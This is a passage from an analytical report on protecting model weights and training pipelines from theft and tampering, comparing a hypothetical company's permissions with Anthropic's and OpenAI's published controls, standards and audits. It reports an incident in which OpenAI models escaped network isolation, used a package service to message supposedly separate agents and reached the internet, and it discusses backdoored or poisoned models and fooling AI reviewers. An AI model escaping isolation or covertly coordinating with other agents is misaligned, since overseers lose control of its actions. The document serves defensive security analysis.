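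Kalu and Davis also doubt that registries are as secure as the objection assumes. Attackers broke into RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby language, in 2013, and a fault found in 2016 could have let someone replace certain packages. Their argument relies on history rather than measurement, so they can't say how often a signature would have prevented harm.

At Larkfield, whether a signature adds protection beyond the recorded digest depends on the attacker. None of Larkfield's pipeline roles can edit a registered digest, so the digest already stops an attacker who has taken over one of those roles from swapping a registered file. A signature adds protection against a registry administrator, a flaw in MLflow or a stolen GitHub owner account, as long as at least one required signature comes from outside the system the attacker controls. Signatures also help with the base model, which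 Larkfield downloads from a public site. If the publisher signs its releases, Larkfield can check the first download too, whereas its own digest can reveal only later changes.

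## What AI developers, standards and outside reviewers report

Larkfield's customers cannot see who holds the company's keys, and the same is true for people who use models from OpenAI or Anthropic. They can read a company's account of its own controls, but even a detailed account is weak evidence. They can also read standards and laws, which record what the drafters thought necessary rather than what companies do. Someone from outside has to examine the systems to confirm that a control exists and works.

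### Anthropic's account of its controls

In May 2025 Anthropic described the security behind its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections for its more capable models. Employees who need access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and their access expires automatically. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* had proposed a similar rule in July 2023 for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model. Those systems would include model registries.

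A developer could use both this approval and Larkfield's, which works differently. Anthropic's approver lets a colleague work with the weights before anyone knows what the colleague will do, while Larkfield's reviewer approves one finished version after seeing its scores. Anthropic's rule therefore protects better against a stolen account than against a dishonest employee with a plausible reason.

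Anthropic also tightened the rules for code repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure. Some changes need extra reviews, specific teams own the critical files, and engineers must sign every commit cryptographically. Someone who stole only a token for pushing code would usually lack the signing key.

Anthropic's build pipeline checks signatures and follows SLSA, a framework for grading provenance. Its non-binding plans from October 2024 also included requiring provenance records for software packages. Both statements seem to concern software, and neither describes a signed record linking a checkpoint to the training run that produced it.

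Anthropic gives less detail about automated jobs. Its two-person rule covers employees, but a training job has to save checkpoints without waiting for someone to approve each one. Anthropic also mentions role-based access with least privilege, which could mean four narrow roles like Larkfield's or something much broader. Its closest equivalent to a promotion gate is a requirement that outside partners running its models verify integrity and control who can approve a deployment.

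### OpenAI's account of its controls

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists encryption, monitoring, multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights. It does not specify which actions need approval, and it does not mention build provenance or the identities of automated pipelines. OpenAI calls the list non-exhaustive, so the company may have controls that the framework does not mention.

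Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders decide on releases and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out how safeguards change as a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release. A model must pass a safety review before each move.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese summary, reports that the review covers both the model and its safeguards. Before staff can use a model outside its isolated environment, OpenAI tests the model's behaviour, partly by replaying recorded coding sessions. Public release involves more tests, including tests by outsiders for the most capable models.

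None of the checks in the summary compares the checkpoint's digest with that of the file OpenAI tested, so it is unclear whether the review covers the checkpoint's integrity. If no control protects the checkpoint's integrity, someone could swap the file after the original has passed.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) also proposes requiring a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior managers would review this argument and each could veto the run.

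Under the same guidelines, developers should make it easy to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading another model's answers. These records would also help after a poisoning, because a poisoned model can pass its behaviour to other models through those uses. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules are a poor guide to the rest of the industry, and Google DeepMind, Meta or a Chinese developer may have stricter or looser ones. Companies that publish their weights have different priorities. DeepSeek, for example, has little reason to fear theft of a model that anyone can download, but if somebody altered the files before publication, everyone who downloaded them would get the altered model.

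### Theft and alteration in company plans

ASL-3 is a standard against theft that requires Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal model weights. The attack routes the company considered end with data leaving its systems.

One of the company's main new controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, for example, copying a 140-gigabyte model would take about 39 hours, which gives the company time to notice. The limit does not stop an attacker from editing a few neurons in the stored model, as Zeng and colleagues did.

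A larger gap is that ASL-3 does not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Almost any employee who could alter a checkpoint by hand would fit that definition, though the two-person rule still makes such tampering harder.

Anthropic's later plans put more emphasis on preventing alteration of its models. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) defines security as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. By January 2027, the company aims to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them, partly to check that nobody has manipulated the training. By July 2027, it aims to complete most of a list of improvements that would protect weights and training. The public roadmap has redactions, so outsiders may struggle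 to judge whether the company has met these goals.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a prototype, running on live traffic, that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic was concerned that skilled attackers might one day modify a model after training. Such a check could detect a swapped file even if the attacker had also changed the registry's records. Like a digest, it could not detect a backdoor planted during training. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing the text that passes between its internal systems, and the signing revealed one rare, harmless fault.

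Anthropic has also stopped routinely reviewing a sample of data from the later stages of training against its published principles for the model's behaviour. It did so after the check found nothing that its other reviews had missed. Sampling is a weak defence against a small amount of poisoned data. If the data contained 250 poisoned documents, a random sample of one in every 1,000 documents would have about a 22% chance of including any of them, and the reviewer would still have to recognise a poisoned document.

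### What standards and laws ask for

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, level 4 most standard operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 most of those states' top-priority operations. The levels measure protection against theft, but many access limits that help prevent theft would also hinder someone trying to change a model.

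Other documents divide their attention differently:

| Document | Main concern | What it asks about alteration |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels (2024) | Theft of weights | Little directly |
| NIST's secure-development profile for generative AI (2024) | Theft and alteration | Protect weights and training data from unauthorised changes, and provide digests or signatures |
| Joint government guidance on AI data security (2025) | Alteration of data | Sign data, verify its digests and record changes |
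| Security chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI code (2025) | Unauthorised access, release and theft | Guard against insiders, including sabotage by AI models |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (2025) | Theft and alteration | Publish how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes |

Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, comes closest to the controls Larkfield uses, but its profile is voluntary. In August 2025 NIST also proposed security controls specifically for AI developers, as one of several "overlays" on its general catalogue. The joint guidance from security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand would help Larkfield protect its support conversations, but it is less useful for deciding who may promote a model.

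California's law binds large developers but mainly requires them to describe their approach. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to both the California law and the EU code. Integrity is a stated goal of the framework, but the protections it lists include no digest or signature check for weights.

California's law also counts an unauthorised change to weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader definition that would include any deliberate, malicious and unauthorised modification. Under that definition, a backdoor found before it hurt anyone would count as a critical safety incident.

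Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a more demanding standard for the whole industry. For models that could do the work of top research teams, it recommends protecting weights against theft and modification at roughly RAND's security level 4. It also recommends limits on insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, and mentions unauthorised changes to models among the risks. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally.

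Most of these documents set a goal and let the developer decide how to arrange permissions. Larkfield could give training, registration and promotion one shared role, encrypt the bucket and log every access, and still satisfy much of the documents' wording.

### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic and OpenAI report ISO 27001 certification, which covers how an organisation manages security, and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside accountant tests whether chosen controls worked over a period of time. The audited company has considerable influence over which controls a SOC 2 audit covers.

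At Larkfield, such an auditor might confirm that each of the year's 17 releases had an approver. Version 42 would pass, although its reviewer approved it in nine seconds. The auditor might never ask whether the training job could also assume the promotion role.

Anthropic reports that outside auditors examined the early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, which it does not list. A design audit can find a missing control but does not establish that the controls work in practice. Anthropic hires penetration testers to check this by simulating attacks, but the only public account of their findings is the company's own.

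In May 2026, OpenAI's framework listed isolated model execution with restricted network access by default. In July, OpenAI's models escaped such isolation and broke into Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞, the models wrote files to an internal service that supplied software packages, then used it to pass messages between agents that were meant to be separate and to reach the internet. METR, an evaluation group, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own investigation.

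The incident is relevant to pipeline permissions, although it did not involve altered weights. A research job that only needs to download packages should not be able to write to the service that supplies them. A reader could not have learned from a list of controls that this write permission existed.

Critics without inside access have to argue from published policies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* notes that ASL-3 promises protection against corporate espionage teams, and takes this to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The challenge is reasonable, but it concerns theft and does not show who can access the weights.

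The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies that met the White House's AI task force (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that board reviews also have a January deadline. The agreement is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

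The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards, so at first they may have no agreed minimum to measure a company against. An auditor hired to monitor model safety might also concentrate on dangerous capabilities and never check a cloud role's trust policy. A useful pipeline audit would include practical tests, such as trying to promote a model with the training job's credentials or tracing a live model back to its training run.

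Auditors also depend on the companies that hire them. In September, Lehane (2026) stated OpenAI's support for two California bills on this subject in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. One would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and the other would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outsiders usually get.

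### Whether tight controls slow research

Researchers often need to try many small changes quickly, and waiting for approval can interrupt that work. If Larkfield's engineers ran 40 experiments a week and each experiment waited 15 minutes for approval, they would lose ten hours a week. The same wait for 17 releases a year adds up to about four hours.

Anthropic reports that its stricter code reviews did not significantly reduce engineering speed, partly because its AI model Claude helps review routine changes. The company gives no measurements, and it has reason to understate how much its own controls slow work. Using an AI model for part of the review saves time, but an attacker might learn to fool the model.

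More drastic measures, such as isolated networks, disrupt work more. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would slow its work, but it did not publish a figure. It also planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. Isolation probably causes less disruption for those systems than for research, because running a finished model is more routine.

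Creating a separate access role for promoting models takes an engineer perhaps a few days, so competition is a weak reason not to do it. Competition is a more serious objection to pausing development or rebuilding a company's whole network. Anthropic's policy argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

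Weak security controls can also interrupt research for days. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model reached the internet through a faulty network setting. The fault did not involve access to weights.

A common compromise is to give researchers wide freedom with experimental models and apply strict rules to release candidates. Anthropic's 2024 plans included research tools that let people work without direct access to the weights, which would reduce the need for approvals. Larkfield could go further and give its engineers a separate storage bucket where they can change any checkpoint. No role in the release pipeline could read from it. If an experiment succeeded, the engineers would submit the code for review and the pipeline would retrain the model from scratch.

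A developer will not repeat a months-long training run to obtain a clean copy, so an experimental model may become the release candidate. The strict rules therefore have to apply from the first day of any run that might lead to a release. They also have to cover any experimental model that writes training data for a release candidate or grades its answers.

Some experimental models need protection even if nobody plans to release them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that security standards should extend to models used only inside a company, and notes that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already requires extra safeguards during development for the most dangerous models. Staff may also use an internal model to write code. 日本時事新聞 reports that models OpenAI staff use can access the company's source code and internal infrastructure. A backdoor in such a model could let an attacker into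 the pipeline that builds the company's next model.
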